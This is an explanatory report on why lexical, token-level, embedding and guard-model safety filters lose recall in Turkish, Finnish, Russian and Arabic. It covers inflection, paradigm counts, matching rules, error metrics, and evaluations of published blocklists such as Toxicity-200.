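# How morphologically rich languages defeat lexical and token-level safety filters

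## Word forms, filters and error rates

A safety filter is software that checks text and blocks it, hides it or sends it to a human reviewer if it appears harmful. Social networks filter users' posts. Companies that offer AI chatbots filter users' requests and the model's answers, and some developers also filter the text they use to train models. Many of these filters compare the text with a list of words or letter sequences, or measure how similar it is to known harmful examples.

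English suits that kind of comparison because its words have few forms. The noun *book*, for example, becomes *books* and little else. In a morphologically rich language, which marks much of its grammar inside the word, a single word can have dozens of forms, and in theory thousands. Russian, Finnish, Turkish and Arabic are all morphologically rich, but they build their forms in quite different ways, so a filter that works for one language may fail for another.

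A filter may perform worse in Turkish than in English for reasons other than word forms. Its developers may have had fewer Turkish examples to train or test it on. Russian and Arabic also use different scripts from English, and people sometimes write both languages in Latin letters. Rich morphology, scarce data and a different script often occur together, so comparing only Arabic with English does little to show which of them causes the errors. Comparing Arabic, Finnish, Russian and Turkish helps separate the causes because each language combines these factors differently. Finnish and Turkish use the Latin alphabet, while Russian has an enormous amount of text online and far fewer forms per word than Finnish. A language can also have plenty of text but few labelled examples. Safaya, Kurtuluş and colleagues (2022), in *MUKAYESE*, a set of Turkish language-processing tests, point out that Turkish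 does not count as under-resourced, yet few research communities work on it and organised benchmarks were missing.

### The parts of a word

A morpheme is the smallest piece of a word that carries a meaning or a grammatical function. *Books* has two, *book* and the plural *-s*. The stem is the part of a word that endings attach to. A word's lemma is its dictionary form, and its paradigm is the full set of its inflected forms. The English lemma *write* has a paradigm of five: *write, writes, wrote, written, writing*. A paradigm can also be laid out as a grid, with one slot for each combination of grammatical features. Two slots can hold the same spelling, as *put* does in the present and the past. Published counts of "forms" often include every slot rather than only the distinct spellings.

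Inflection produces the forms within a paradigm, while derivation makes a new word with its own dictionary entry, as when *write* yields *writer*. One very productive Turkish suffix turns *yol*, "road", into *yolcu*, "traveller", and *şeker*, "candy", into a word for someone who sells candy or someone who loves it (Şehitoğlu and Bozsahin, *Morphological Productivity in the Lexicon*). An inflected form normally keeps the meaning of its lemma, but a derived word can mean something different, so a filter that treats every derivative of a harmful word as harmful will sometimes be wrong.

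Case is inflection that marks a noun's role in the sentence. English keeps a remnant of it in *he* and *him*. Finnish uses case endings where English uses prepositions. GiellaLT's *Documenting the tags of the Finnish analyser*, the manual for a program that takes Finnish words apart, lists *valo* ("light"), *valossa* ("in light"), *valosta* ("from light") and *valotta* ("without light").

Agglutinative languages build words by adding a chain of affixes, each with one meaning. Turkish is agglutinative, and Finnish largely is too. Russian relies on fusional inflection, in which one ending carries several grammatical meanings at once, such as number and case, and can't be divided into a piece for each. Arabic also uses endings, but much of its word-building happens inside the stem, where a root, usually three consonants, is slotted into a pattern of vowels and extra consonants. Arabic also has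 clitics, small words written joined to their neighbour, such as those for "and", "with" or "their". These labels describe tendencies, and Finnish endings sometimes merge with the stem or with each other. Finnish has clitics too.

### One noun in four languages

The Turkish word for "book" is *kitap*. Adding the plural *-lar*, the possessive *-ımız* ("our") and the case ending *-dan* ("from") gives *kitaplarımızdan*, "from our books", which leaves the stem unchanged. But the final *p* of this noun softens to *b* before a vowel, so "the book" as the object of a sentence is *kitabı*. Şehitoğlu and Bozsahin contrast *çocuk kitabı okudu*, "the child read the book", with *çocuk kitap okudu*, "the child read a book". Suffix vowels also adjust to the vowel before them, a rule called vowel harmony, and some suffix consonants adjust too, so the ending for "in" or "at" can be *-de, -da, -te* or *-ta*.

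Turkish speakers can also alternate derivation and inflection within one word. In *Spelling Correction in Agglutinative Languages*, Oflazer gives an example he calls exaggerated, an adverb with eleven morphemes after the root *uygar* ("civilized"). It means roughly "behaving as though you were among the people we may be unable to civilize". Everyday Turkish words are much shorter but are formed in the same way.

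The *t* in Finnish *katu*, "street", becomes *d* when certain endings close the second syllable, as in *kadun*, "of the street", and *kadulla*, "on the street". This change, known as consonant gradation, is regular but does not affect every form. The *t* remains in *katuun*, "into the street", and *katumme*, "our street". More suffixes can follow the case ending in a fixed order, as in *kadullammekin*, "on our street, too". Many Finnish nouns have no such alternation. Every form that GiellaLT gives for *valo*, "light", begins with *valo*.

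Russian *drug* (друг), "friend", has fewer forms, and they are less transparent. In *druga*, "of a friend", the ending *-a* marks both the genitive case and the singular. The same form also serves as the direct object, because Russian treats nouns for people and animals differently from nouns for things. On another noun, *-a* can mean something else, as in *kniga*, "book", which is the dictionary form. The plural *druz'ya* (друзья), "friends", has a changed stem, with *z* in place of *g*, and the other plural forms follow it (*druzey*, "of friends"; *druz'yam*, "to friends"). Six cases in two numbers make twelve slots, which this noun fills with ten different spellings.

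In Arabic, "book" is *kitāb* and "books" is *kutub*. The consonants k-t-b stay and the vowels between them change, which grammarians call a broken plural. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a large test of whether language models can produce correct Arabic forms, gives another example, the word for "committee", from the root l-j-n, whose plural is *lijān*. Clitics can also attach to both ends of a word. "And with their book" is *wa-bi-kitābihim*, written as one word, وبكتابهم. Verbs also take clitics at both ends. *A Panoramic Survey of Natural Language Processing in the Arab World* (2020) cites the single word *wa-sa-ya-drus-uuna-ha*, meaning "and they will study it".

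Arabic spelling adds ambiguity because writers normally leave out the marks for short vowels. *Kutub* is written كتب, which also spells *kataba*, "he wrote". *The SAMER Arabic Text Simplification Corpus* (2024) gives an example of a string that can be read as "he taught her", "he studied it" or "her lesson". Out of context, a word of written Standard Arabic has about twelve possible analyses on average, according to earlier work cited in *Morphosyntactic Tagging with Pre-trained Language Models for Arabic and its Dialects* (2021). The same paper notes that the spoken dialects have dropped noun case and verb mood, while many of them take more clitics than the standard language. A filter tuned to newspaper Arabic therefore has to handle a somewhat different set of forms on social media.

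| Language | Form | Meaning | Does the dictionary spelling survive inside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | *kitabı* | the book (object) | No, *p* has become *b* |
| Turkish | *kitaplarımızdan* | from our books | Yes, at the start |
| Finnish | *kadun*, *kadulla* | of the street, on the street | No, *t* has become *d* |
| Russian | *druga* | of a friend | Yes, at the start |
| Russian | *druz'ya* | friends | No, *g* has become *z* |
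| Arabic | *kutub* | books | No, the long *ā* and its letter are gone |
| Arabic | *wa-bi-kitābihim* | and with their book | Yes, in the middle |

The longest words in the table keep the dictionary spelling. Changes inside the stem alter that spelling, and they occur in short, common forms.

### How many forms there are

Counts of word forms differ widely between sources, mostly because authors disagree about what belongs in a paradigm. The most comparable set comes from *On the Complexity and Typology of Inflectional Morphological Systems* (2018), which counts slots in UniMorph, a database of inflection tables drawn largely from Wiktionary. English has 2 slots for a noun and 5 for a verb, Russian has 12 and 25, Turkish has 108 and 120, and Arabic has 36 and 112. A Finnish noun has 28. (The printed table swaps its noun and verb headings, as the English row shows.) That paper gives no figure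 for Finnish verbs, but *The SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task on Unsupervised Morphological Paradigm Completion* (2020), which reports on a competition in reconstructing paradigms from raw text, gives 141 for Finnish. This is presumably a verb count, since its English and Turkish figures match the verb counts above.

| Language | Slots per noun | Slots per verb | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 5 | |
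| Russian | 12 | 25 | |
| Turkish | 108 | 120 | Oflazer: about 170 basic forms per noun |
| Finnish | 28 | 141 | Oflazer: about 2,000 per noun, 12,000 per verb |
| Arabic | 36 | 112 | Reda and colleagues: at most 54 per noun and about 234 per verb, before clitics |

The often-cited figure of 2,000 forms for a Finnish noun comes from multiplying the possible endings. *Studying negative evidence in Finnish language corpora* (Nikolaev and Bermel, 2023) lists two numbers, fifteen cases, five possessive suffixes and a handful of clitics. The accusative usually looks like the nominative or the genitive, which leaves fourteen cases. Two of those, the comitative ("together with") and the instructive ("by means of"), occur almost only in the plural, so there are 12 singular and 14 plural combinations. Each of these 26 can stand without a possessive suffix or take one of the five, which gives 156 forms.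 The standard estimate, from Karlsson and Koskenniemi in 1985, is about 150 core forms. Clitics such as *-kin* ("too") and *-ko* (which turns a word into a question) can attach to each core form in about a dozen ways, singly or in combination, and add roughly 1,850 more. GiellaLT notes that a word can in theory take any number of clitics, though more than three is unusual.

Finnish verbs can have 10,000 or more forms for a similar reason. Their participles and some of their infinitives behave like nouns or adjectives, so several forms of each verb take many of the same inflections as nouns. *Paradigm Competition in Inflection* puts the maximum at 12,000 to 15,000 forms per verb.

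Arabic clitics increase the totals even more. Reda and colleagues calculate that the 19,844 nouns in their lexicon could yield at most about 1.07 million entries without clitics and 2.73 billion with them, or about 137,600 per noun. They call this a hypothetical maximum. In Turkish, the growth comes mainly from derivation. Oflazer reports an estimate of millions of forms per word when derived forms are counted. Şehitoğlu and Bozsahin had a computer generate every form for a lexicon of 40 Turkish roots and got about 2,800 entries, or 70 per root.

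Finnish nouns take only a small share of their possible forms in actual text. Nikolaev and Bermel looked up all the forms of 2,000 of the most frequent Finnish nouns in 84 million words of online discussion and found an average of 52 different forms per noun. Of the 2,000 theoretical combinations of endings, 699 occurred at all, and 77% of the distinct forms had no clitic. Anyone who maintains a word list therefore has to deal with dozens of forms per noun, plus a long tail of rare ones.

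Even dozens of forms are enough to matter to a filter. *Auto*, "car", occurred 55,940 times in that corpus, in 193 different forms, and only 11,973 of those occurrences were the bare dictionary form. A filter that listed only *auto* and matched only whole words would have flagged about one mention in five. Six of the forms together account for 68% of the occurrences. *Auto* is a very common noun. A rarer word would show fewer forms in the same corpus, but it would be harder to predict which ones.

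Compounds enlarge the set again. Finnish writers join nouns freely, as in *katuvalo*, "streetlight", and no paradigm table lists the results.

The size of a word's paradigm is also a poor guide to how hard its forms are to predict. The 2018 UniMorph study trained a neural network to predict a word's forms from its other forms and tested it on words held out of the training data. Turkish, Finnish and Arabic nouns have many forms but were fairly predictable, scoring 0.26, 0.11 and 0.21 on a scale where higher means less predictable. Russian nouns, with only 12 slots, scored 1.67. None of the 36 languages in the study combined a very large paradigm with very high unpredictability, and this pattern was unlikely to be chance in a permutation test (p below 0.05 for nouns and for verbs). A program with the right rules can therefore generate most forms of a listed Finnish word, while a Russian list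 requires fewer forms but more knowledge of each word to generate them.

### Four kinds of filter

A lexical filter, or blocklist, flags text that contains an entry from a list of words or patterns. The list's writer decides whether an entry must match a whole word, in which case *book* does not flag *books*, or can also match at the beginning of a word or anywhere in the text. A pattern can also allow alternatives, such as *kita* followed by either *p* or *b*. Blocklists need almost no computing power, and a moderator can easily see which entry caused a decision. They screen user names, posts, game chat, prompts (the requests people type to a model) and model output. Developers also use them to filter training data, where one listed word may remove a whole page.

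A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, often pieces of words, for a language model to process. A token-level filter applies a rule or score to single tokens or short token sequences rather than to the meaning of the text. One common version sets the probability of certain tokens to zero while a model is generating its answer, so that the model cannot produce them. Another scores each token of a prompt by how improbable it is in its context and flags the prompt when the scores are too high. These filters run inside or directly beside a language model, so they act mainly on prompts and output.

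An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text, so that similar meanings lie close together. An embedding filter computes the embedding of a new text and compares it with the stored embeddings of texts that people have labelled harmful. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, *u·v* / (|*u*| |*v*|), which equals 1 when the embeddings *u* and *v* point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, say 0.8, the filter flags the text. Some developers instead train a small classifier on the embeddings. Platforms can run such filters on posts, chatbot operators on prompts, and model developers on training data. These filters can flag a text without matching a particular word, but how well they work depends a good deal on whether the embedding of an unfamiliar inflected form is close to that of its lemma.

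A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In a chatbot, it normally checks the request before the main model receives it and the answer before the user does. Because it processes whole sentences, it can in principle separate a threat from a news report about a threat, which no word list can do. It takes far more computing time per message than a blocklist. How well it handles word forms depends on its training data. Reda and colleagues found in 2026 that language models still had trouble generating Arabic word forms, especially those that were rare, had clitics or were new to the models. Producing a form is harder than recognising one, so this result does not by itself count against guard models, but it is a reason to test them on inflected text.

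The four designs also differ in how much per-language engineering they need, that is, how many word lists, analysers, rules, thresholds or labelled data sets people must make by hand for each language. A blocklist needs a new list for every language. One multilingual guard model can serve dozens of languages without such work, provided it stays accurate in each.

### Measuring the errors

Every filter makes mistakes both by letting harmful messages through and by flagging harmless ones. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful, and its filter flags 60 messages, 40 of them harmful. The filter has missed 10 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 20 harmless ones.

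Precision is the share of flagged texts that are in fact harmful, here 40 / 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, 40 / 50, or 80%. The miss rate is the rest, the share of harmful texts that a filter lets through, 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a filter flags, 20 / 950, or 2.1%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

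F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Now suppose the messages are in a heavily inflected language and the list contains only dictionary forms. Because it misses other inflected forms, the filter catches 10 harmful messages instead of 40 and flags only 5 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but real counts would affect the measures in the same way.

| | Few word forms | Many word forms |
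|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged, of 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless messages flagged, of 950 | 20 | 5 |
| Precision | 67% | 67% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 95.5% |

Precision has not changed and the false-positive rate has improved, so a platform that checked only the messages its filter flagged would notice nothing wrong. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, has fallen by only 1.5 percentage points, even though the filter now catches a quarter of the harmful messages it caught before. A filter that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate. Safaya and colleagues warn against using accuracy on unbalanced data for this reason, and harmful text is nearly always a small minority.

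Researchers who study offensive language often report macro-F1 instead, which is the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for harmless ones. In the first column, macro-F1 is 0.86, while F1 for harmful texts alone is 0.73. Macro-F1 is higher because harmless messages are easy to classify correctly, so the two scores are not comparable.

Precision also depends on how common harmful text is. If only 5 messages in 1,000 were harmful, a filter with the same 80% recall and 2.1% false-positive rate would flag 4 of them along with about 21 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 16%. A filter that handles Finnish and Arabic equally well can therefore have higher precision in Finnish only because the Finnish test set contains a larger share of harmful text.

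Embedding filters and many guard models produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold. AUC summarises such a filter's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

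A filter with a high AUC in each language can still miss harmful text when all the languages share one threshold. Subtracting 0.3 from each of those five scores, as might happen in a language less common in the filter's training data, leaves the AUC at 0.83 because the order of the scores does not change. With the threshold at 0.5, however, the filter catches both harmful texts before the shift and only one after it.

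## Blocklists and the forms they miss

A basic blocklist filter converts the message to lower case, so that *Street* and *street* count as the same word. It then splits the text at spaces and punctuation marks, looks up each word in the list, and flags the message if it finds a match. Suppose an English list contains *street* and *car*, and someone writes "There were two cars in the street." The filter misses *cars* but finds *street*, so it flags the sentence. In Finnish the sentence is *Kadulla oli kaksi autoa*, and the corresponding list contains *katu* and *auto*. None of the four words in the sentence is on that list, so the filter lets the message through.

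A moderator who wants to catch the Finnish sentence can either list more forms or loosen the matching rule so that one entry catches several. A program can search 100,000 entries about as fast as 100, but a longer list takes more work to write and check.

### Looser matching

Whole-word matching catches only the listed forms. Prefix matching, which flags every word that begins with an entry, suits languages that add endings to a stable stem but works less well when the stem changes.

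| Entry, matched as a prefix | Forms it catches | Forms it misses | Other words it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish *kitap*, "book" | *kitaplarımızdan*, "from our books" | *kitabı*, "the book" (object) | *kitapçı*, "bookseller" |
| Finnish *katu*, "street" | *katuun*, "into the street" | *kadun*, "of the street" | *katumus*, "remorse" |
| Russian *drug*, "friend" | *druga*, "of a friend" | *druz'ya*, "friends" | *drugoy*, "other" |
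| Arabic *kitāb*, "book" | *kitābihim*, "their book" | *kutub*, "books"; *wa-bi-kitābihim*, "and with their book" | *kitāba*, "writing" |

A shorter prefix can help. *Kita* catches both *kitap* and *kitabı*, and few unrelated Turkish words begin that way (*kitabe*, "inscription", is one). But the Finnish *katu* and *kadun* share only *ka*, which also begins *kala* ("fish"), *kahvi* ("coffee") and many other words. The Arabic spellings of *kitāb* and *kutub*, كتاب and كتب, diverge after the first two letters.

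Regular expressions, which are patterns that allow alternatives, can match a stem that changes. The pattern "*ka*, then *t* or *d*, then *u*" finds both *katu* and *kadun*. It also finds *katumus*, and *kadun* has a second meaning, "I regret". In Arabic, a pattern that makes the long-vowel letter optional finds "book" and "books", but also *kataba*, "he wrote", which is spelled the same as the plural. Listing the permitted endings would exclude *katumus*, but the author would then be writing a small grammar by hand, one word at a time. The author would also need to know which words alternate, because *auto* keeps its *t* in *auton*, "of the car".

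Substring matching looks for a blocklist entry anywhere in the text. It is the only simple rule that finds *kitāb* inside *wa-bi-kitābihim*, where clitics come before the noun, but it also flags harmless words that happen to contain an entry. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, warns them about this "Scunthorpe problem", named after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. Its example is a filter that turns *assistance* into *\*\*\*istance*.

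Such accidents happen more often with short entries and long words. An entry of *k* letters can begin at *L* − *k* + 1 places in a word of *L* letters, so a four-letter entry has five possible places in English *suitcase* and eight in its Finnish equivalent, *matkalaukku*. That word contains *kala*, "fish", across the boundary between *matka* ("journey") and *laukku* ("bag"), and every new compound creates another boundary where this can happen. Finnish *yö*, "night", appears inside *työ* ("work") and *syödä* ("to eat"). A short noun can also look the same as a grammatical ending. Turkish *in* means "lair", but *-in* is one form of the genitive ending, as in *evin*, "of the house", so a substring entry for the noun would flag a large share of ordinary Turkish messages.

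Even whole-word matching produces false positives when two words share a form. A Russian list that includes *druga*, "of a friend", will flag *drug druga*, which means "each other". List authors sometimes replace an ambiguous word with a phrase that has only the harmful meaning, but phrases inflect too. *Turkish Delights* (2024), a collection of Turkish euphemisms, gives the example of *hayata gözlerini yummak*, "to close one's eyes to life", whose verb can appear as *yumdu*, *yummuş*, *yumduğunda* and many other forms. Turkish word order is also flexible, so the words may not appear in the listed order. Listing phrases therefore reduces false positives in Turkish but misses more text than it would in English.

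### How much of a word's use a list covers

A list's coverage of a lemma is the share of that lemma's uses that the listed forms account for. If *n*(*f*) is the number of times the form *f* occurs in a corpus, then

coverage = (sum of *n*(*f*) over the listed forms) / (sum of *n*(*f*) over all forms of the lemma)

Researchers have long measured a word's frequency by adding up the counts of all its forms. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Modern Greek inflection, does so because a Greek verb's dictionary form, the first person singular present, is often rare even when the verb is common. A blocklist containing only dictionary forms would therefore miss many occurrences of common verbs.

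Suppose *book* occurs 700 times in an English corpus and *books* 300 times (invented numbers). A blocklist containing only *book* covers 70% of the uses, and adding *books* covers them all. Nikolaev and Bermel's counts for Finnish *auto* allow the same calculation with real data.

| Noun | Forms listed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| English *book* (invented counts) | 1 | 70% |
| English *book* (invented counts) | 2 | 100% |
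| Finnish *auto* | 1, the dictionary form | 21% |
| Finnish *auto* | 6, the most frequent | 68% |
| Finnish *auto* | 193, all forms found | 100% |

The six most frequent forms of *auto* occur about 6,300 times each on average, and the other 187 about 96 times each. Adding the few most frequent forms to a blocklist therefore catches far more occurrences per entry than adding the rest.

In other languages, a few forms also account for most noun uses. Kettunen, Airio and Järvelin (2007), in *Restricted Inflectional Form Generation in Management of Morphological Keyword Variation*, report that six of the fourteen Finnish cases make up 84–88% of noun uses, and that possessive endings and clitics hardly occur in a corpus of 10.3 million nouns. In Swedish, four forms cover about 81% of noun uses. In Russian, the nominative, genitive and accusative account for 75.7% of noun uses, and 77% of all noun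 uses are singular. If those three cases make up about the same share of singular uses as of plural uses, listing only their singular forms would cover some 58% of noun uses.

Kettunen and colleagues wanted to improve search engines, which have to match words much as blocklists do. They expanded each noun and adjective in a set of short Finnish queries to its nine most frequent forms, under 0.5% of the grammatically possible forms. Mean average precision, a measure of how high the relevant documents rank, was 37.9% with the expanded queries and 22.6% with the original ones. It was 42.8% with the best lemmatiser, a program that reduces words to their dictionary forms, so using nine forms achieved about three-quarters of the lemmatiser's improvement.

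Filtering chat messages is harder than searching newspaper articles, because an article usually repeats its main words, while a message may contain a harmful word only once. If a text mentions a listed lemma *k* times, and each mention takes its form independently, the chance that at least one mention matches the list is 1 − (1 − coverage)^*k*. With the 21% coverage of bare *auto*, the filter catches 21% of texts with one mention, about half of those with three and about 91% of those with ten. Writers tend to repeat the same form, so the real gain from additional mentions is smaller. A list of dictionary forms that works tolerably on long web pages can still fail badly on chat.

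### How people build the lists

Listing every form of each blocked word can make a blocklist many times longer. The Turkish part of UniMorph contains 275,460 forms for 3,579 entries, or about 77 per entry (*Resources for Turkish Natural Language Processing*, 2022). The Russian dictionary behind *pymorphy2*, a program that analyses and generates word forms, has about 5 million forms for 390,000 lemmas, or about 13 each (*Morphological Analyzer and Generator for Russian and Ukrainian Languages*, 2015). Spelling checkers have long had the same problem. They store roots together with rules for inflecting them because a comprehensive list is impractical for such languages, according to *MorfFlex* (2026), a description of a Czech dictionary. Some filter builders reduce the text to lemmas before looking it up, as *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) did with a list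 of rude words.

Most public blocklists are still plain lists of strings, and grammar doesn't explain the differences in their length. One volunteer collection, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, merges older profanity lists and covers 75 languages. It has 12,996 entries for English, 12,639 for Polish, 9,569 for Russian, 1,609 for Arabic, 491 for Turkish and 368 for Finnish. Its compiler attributes the length of the Polish list to "different grammatical variations" and that of the English list to creative spelling. Lists for languages with non-English letters also include transcriptions into plain Latin letters, which inflates the Russian count. If each of the 491 Turkish entries were a separate lemma, a list of all their forms would have nearly 38,000 entries. At Nikolaev and Bermel's average of 52 forms per noun, 368 entries would cover all the forms of about seven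 Finnish nouns.

Russian dominates another collection, TextDetox's *multilingual_toxic_lexicon*, which supports research on rewriting toxic text. Its nine-language version has 157,000 entries, including 141,000 for Russian, 7,360 for Ukrainian, 3,390 for English, 430 for Arabic and 247 for German. Russian and Ukrainian have similar grammars, so inflection alone cannot explain why the Russian list is nineteen times as long as the Ukrainian one. The earlier Russian list that TextDetox incorporated probably contained generated forms. The collection has since grown to 176,000 entries in 14 languages.

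Meta's translation researchers took a more uniform approach with Toxicity-200, a set of word lists for 200 languages published in *No Language Left Behind* (2022). Professional translators worked from an English list, using a template that gave each word's part of speech, register and definition and had separate space for inflected forms. They could add about forty expressions that had no English equivalent, with any number of forms for each, but were told to leave out rare and archaic forms. A second translator could review the result. The median list has 143 entries, while the Czech list has 2,534 and the Polish 2,004. *No Language Left Behind* attributes the length of these two lists to rich inflection. But the volunteer collection has only 343 entries for Czech, so the difference between the two Czech lists reflects the compilers' instructions more than the language.

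Translating blocklists from English also introduces errors. Some Toxicity-200 translators supplied an equivalent for every English entry, even where none existed, so the researchers added a step in which translators first say whether their language has one. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes similar errors from translating 50 English entries automatically with a multilingual dictionary. The results included an Italian idiom that does not exist and *avvitare*, "to screw", whose main meaning is harmless. Native speakers had to remove such entries.

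Other researchers start from text in the language itself. For *ArabDiscrim* (2026), a collection of Arabic Facebook posts about racism and discrimination, two native speakers reviewed a sample of 58,612 posts and noted recurring terms. The team then searched news sites, dictionaries and forums for dialect words. Of 480 candidates, it kept the 87 that appeared in at least three independent sources and that native speakers accepted. The final lexicon has 200 terms. This method finds words that researchers would not find by starting from an English list, but an Arabic filter that uses them must still handle clitics.

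Meta also keeps lists of slurs for its social networks, with a separate list for each "market" (a region or community), because a word can be a slur in one country and harmless in another that speaks the same language. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), regional teams collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing a candidate word, and policy teams decide whether it qualifies. The company audits the lists every year and analyses how people use listed slurs on its platforms, partly to find variations that the lists lack. Software highlights listed words, including those from another market's list, and human reviewers judge whether the use is permissible, for example because someone is reporting or condemning the slur. A reviewer who speaks Turkish will recognise an inflected slur immediately, but the post will reach a reviewer by this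 route only if the software recognises the slur too. Meta does not explain how it handles inflection or how many uses its lists miss.

### The human evaluation of Toxicity-200

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, checked directly whether the Toxicity-200 lists lacked word forms. The study was about "added toxicity", harmful words that appear in a translation but not in its source. They used HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences that a program generates by inserting nouns and descriptions of people into templates, as in "I am a disabled parent." They translated these sentences into 164 languages and searched the output with ETOX, the detector that uses the Toxicity-200 lists. ETOX ignores capitalization, matches whole words or short phrases, and flags a sentence if it finds at least one entry.

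Native speakers then judged every flagged sentence in eight versions of the output. The researchers also selected up to 300 unflagged sentences per language, choosing the topics, templates and nouns most likely to produce toxic translations. The annotators had to mark an unflagged sentence only if it contained a toxic morphological variant of a word already on the list, and to ignore toxic words that the list lacked altogether.

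| Output language | Flagged sentences | Wrongly flagged | Unflagged sentences checked | With a missed word form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 (0.9%) | 279 | 7 (2.5%) |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 (0%) | 279 | 0 (0%) |
| Chinese, Simplified | 49 | 29 (59.2%) | 280 | 0 (0%) |
| Chinese, Traditional | 0 | – | 280 | 2 (0.7%) |
| French | 898 | 1 (0.1%) | 276 | 8 (2.9%) |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 (5.9%) | 255 | 0 (0%) |
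| Persian | 1,192 | 427 (35.8%) | 273 | 0 (0%) |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 (0%) | 271 | 0 (0%) |

Basque and Kinyarwanda both build long words from many affixes, yet the annotators found few missed forms in Basque and none in Kinyarwanda. French, with far simpler inflection, had one more miss than Basque. Annotators counted a flag as wrong when the flagged entry had both a toxic and a harmless meaning and carried the harmless one in that sentence. The wrong flags in Persian and Simplified Chinese have little to do with word forms, since Chinese hardly inflects.

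The lists did well partly because translators had entered variants in the space provided in the template. The lists also had few forms to match, because HolisticBias sentences use singular and plural nouns in a small set of constructions, such as "I love being …" or "What do you think about …?". These require only a few of the case and possessive forms that a Basque or Finnish noun can take. The translation system produces standard spelling, so the lists were not tested on nonstandard spellings. Each description appears in about 780 contexts, so one mistranslated word can recur in hundreds of sentences, and the sample contains fewer independent tests than sentences.

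The percentages are also easy to misread. Costa-jussà and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the share of flagged sentences that were flagged wrongly, and "false-negative rate" for the share of checked unflagged sentences that contained a missed form. For Persian, 35.8% of flagged sentences were flagged wrongly, so precision was 64.2%, while the false-positive rate in the usual sense was around 0.1%. For Basque, 2.5% of the checked unflagged sentences contained a missed form. ETOX correctly flagged 4,757 Basque sentences and left about 468,000 unflagged. If 2.5% of all those unflagged sentences contained a missed form, ETOX would have missed about 11,700 toxic sentences, a miss rate of 71%. The real rate is probably much lower, because the researchers deliberately sampled the riskiest sentences. If only a tenth of the unflagged sentences were like the sample and the rest contained no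 missed forms, the miss rate would be about 20%. The researchers found no misses among 273 Persian sentences, but the true share could still be as high as about 1.1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

*ReSeTOX* (2023), a later paper on reducing toxicity in translation, cites this evaluation as reporting "no lack of morphological variants". That claim is too strong, given the fifteen missed forms in Basque and French. Finnish, Turkish, Russian and Standard Arabic were also among the 164 output languages, but annotators checked none of these four. The evaluation supports only the narrower conclusion that a list with hand-entered variants can cover most of the forms that occur in simple, standard sentences.

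The same lists did much worse on formal text. When Costa-jussà and colleagues applied ETOX to translations of FLORES-200, a general translation test, it flagged 37 sentences across the eight outputs, and only 5 of them were toxic. Toxic words were so rare in that material that most of the flags were harmless uses of ambiguous entries.

### Recall on comments

Recall was much lower on online comments. *No Language Left Behind* tested the lists on comments from a public data set with toxicity labels from Jigsaw, a Google unit. The comments were in English, so the team used its own model to translate them into other languages. About 14% of the comments were toxic. The average in the table covers languages whose translation quality exceeded a set threshold.

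| Comments | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 71.4% | 62.8% | 6.6% |
| French translation | 63.6% | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Average over translations | 22.8% | 56.0% | 2.6% |

On average, the lists missed 77% of the translated toxic comments. Recall and the false-positive rate both fell by more than half while precision changed little, as expected when a filter finds fewer of the word forms in a text, but missing forms are only one possible cause. Machine translation can soften or remove an insult, many lists are short, and some comments are toxic without containing any listed word, which is one reason the English list missed 28.5%. The researchers attribute the lowest scores, which were for Hindi, Kannada, Maithili, Telugu and Magahi, partly to trouble splitting text in those languages' scripts into words. These languages had been excluded from the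 human evaluation for the same reason.

Requiring two different listed items before flagging a comment raised precision to 88.1% in English and 76.0% on average, but recall dropped to 19.7% in English and 3.2% on average. Such a rule lowers recall especially sharply where the list's coverage is low. If a list covers 21% of the uses of each of two words, it will catch both in only about 4% of the texts that contain one use of each.

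Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024), in *The Constant in HATE*, avoided translation by testing on Reddit comments originally written in six languages and labelled by native speakers. They merged five public lexicons and flagged any comment containing a listed word. The false-positive rates below are one minus the recall they report for non-toxic comments.

| Language | List entries | Toxic comments | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
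|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1,831 | 75 of 532 | 24% | 41% | 6% |
| Turkish | 2,782 | 120 of 300 | 61% | 49% | 43% |
| English | 4,316 | 33 of 221 | 55% | 16% | 49% |

This test measures how broad the lists are at least as much as how well they handle word forms, so the higher recall for Turkish than for English is weak evidence against the idea that rich morphology defeats word lists. The filter flagged 43% of the harmless Turkish comments and 49% of the harmless English ones. Flagging half of all comments at random would catch about half of the toxic ones, so the English list did little better than chance. The merged lists include words that merely express negative feeling, which probably explains many of the false alarms.

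In Arabic the list seldom matched anything, toxic or harmless. Clitics could explain this under whole-word matching, but so could a short list or one that lacked dialect words. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) found extremely low recall for two hand-checked lists of words typical of particular dialects. Those lists were for identifying dialects rather than harmful text, but the result suggests vocabulary alone could account for much of the gap. Separating the causes would require running the same Arabic list twice on the same comments, once as it stands and once with all its inflected and cliticised forms added.

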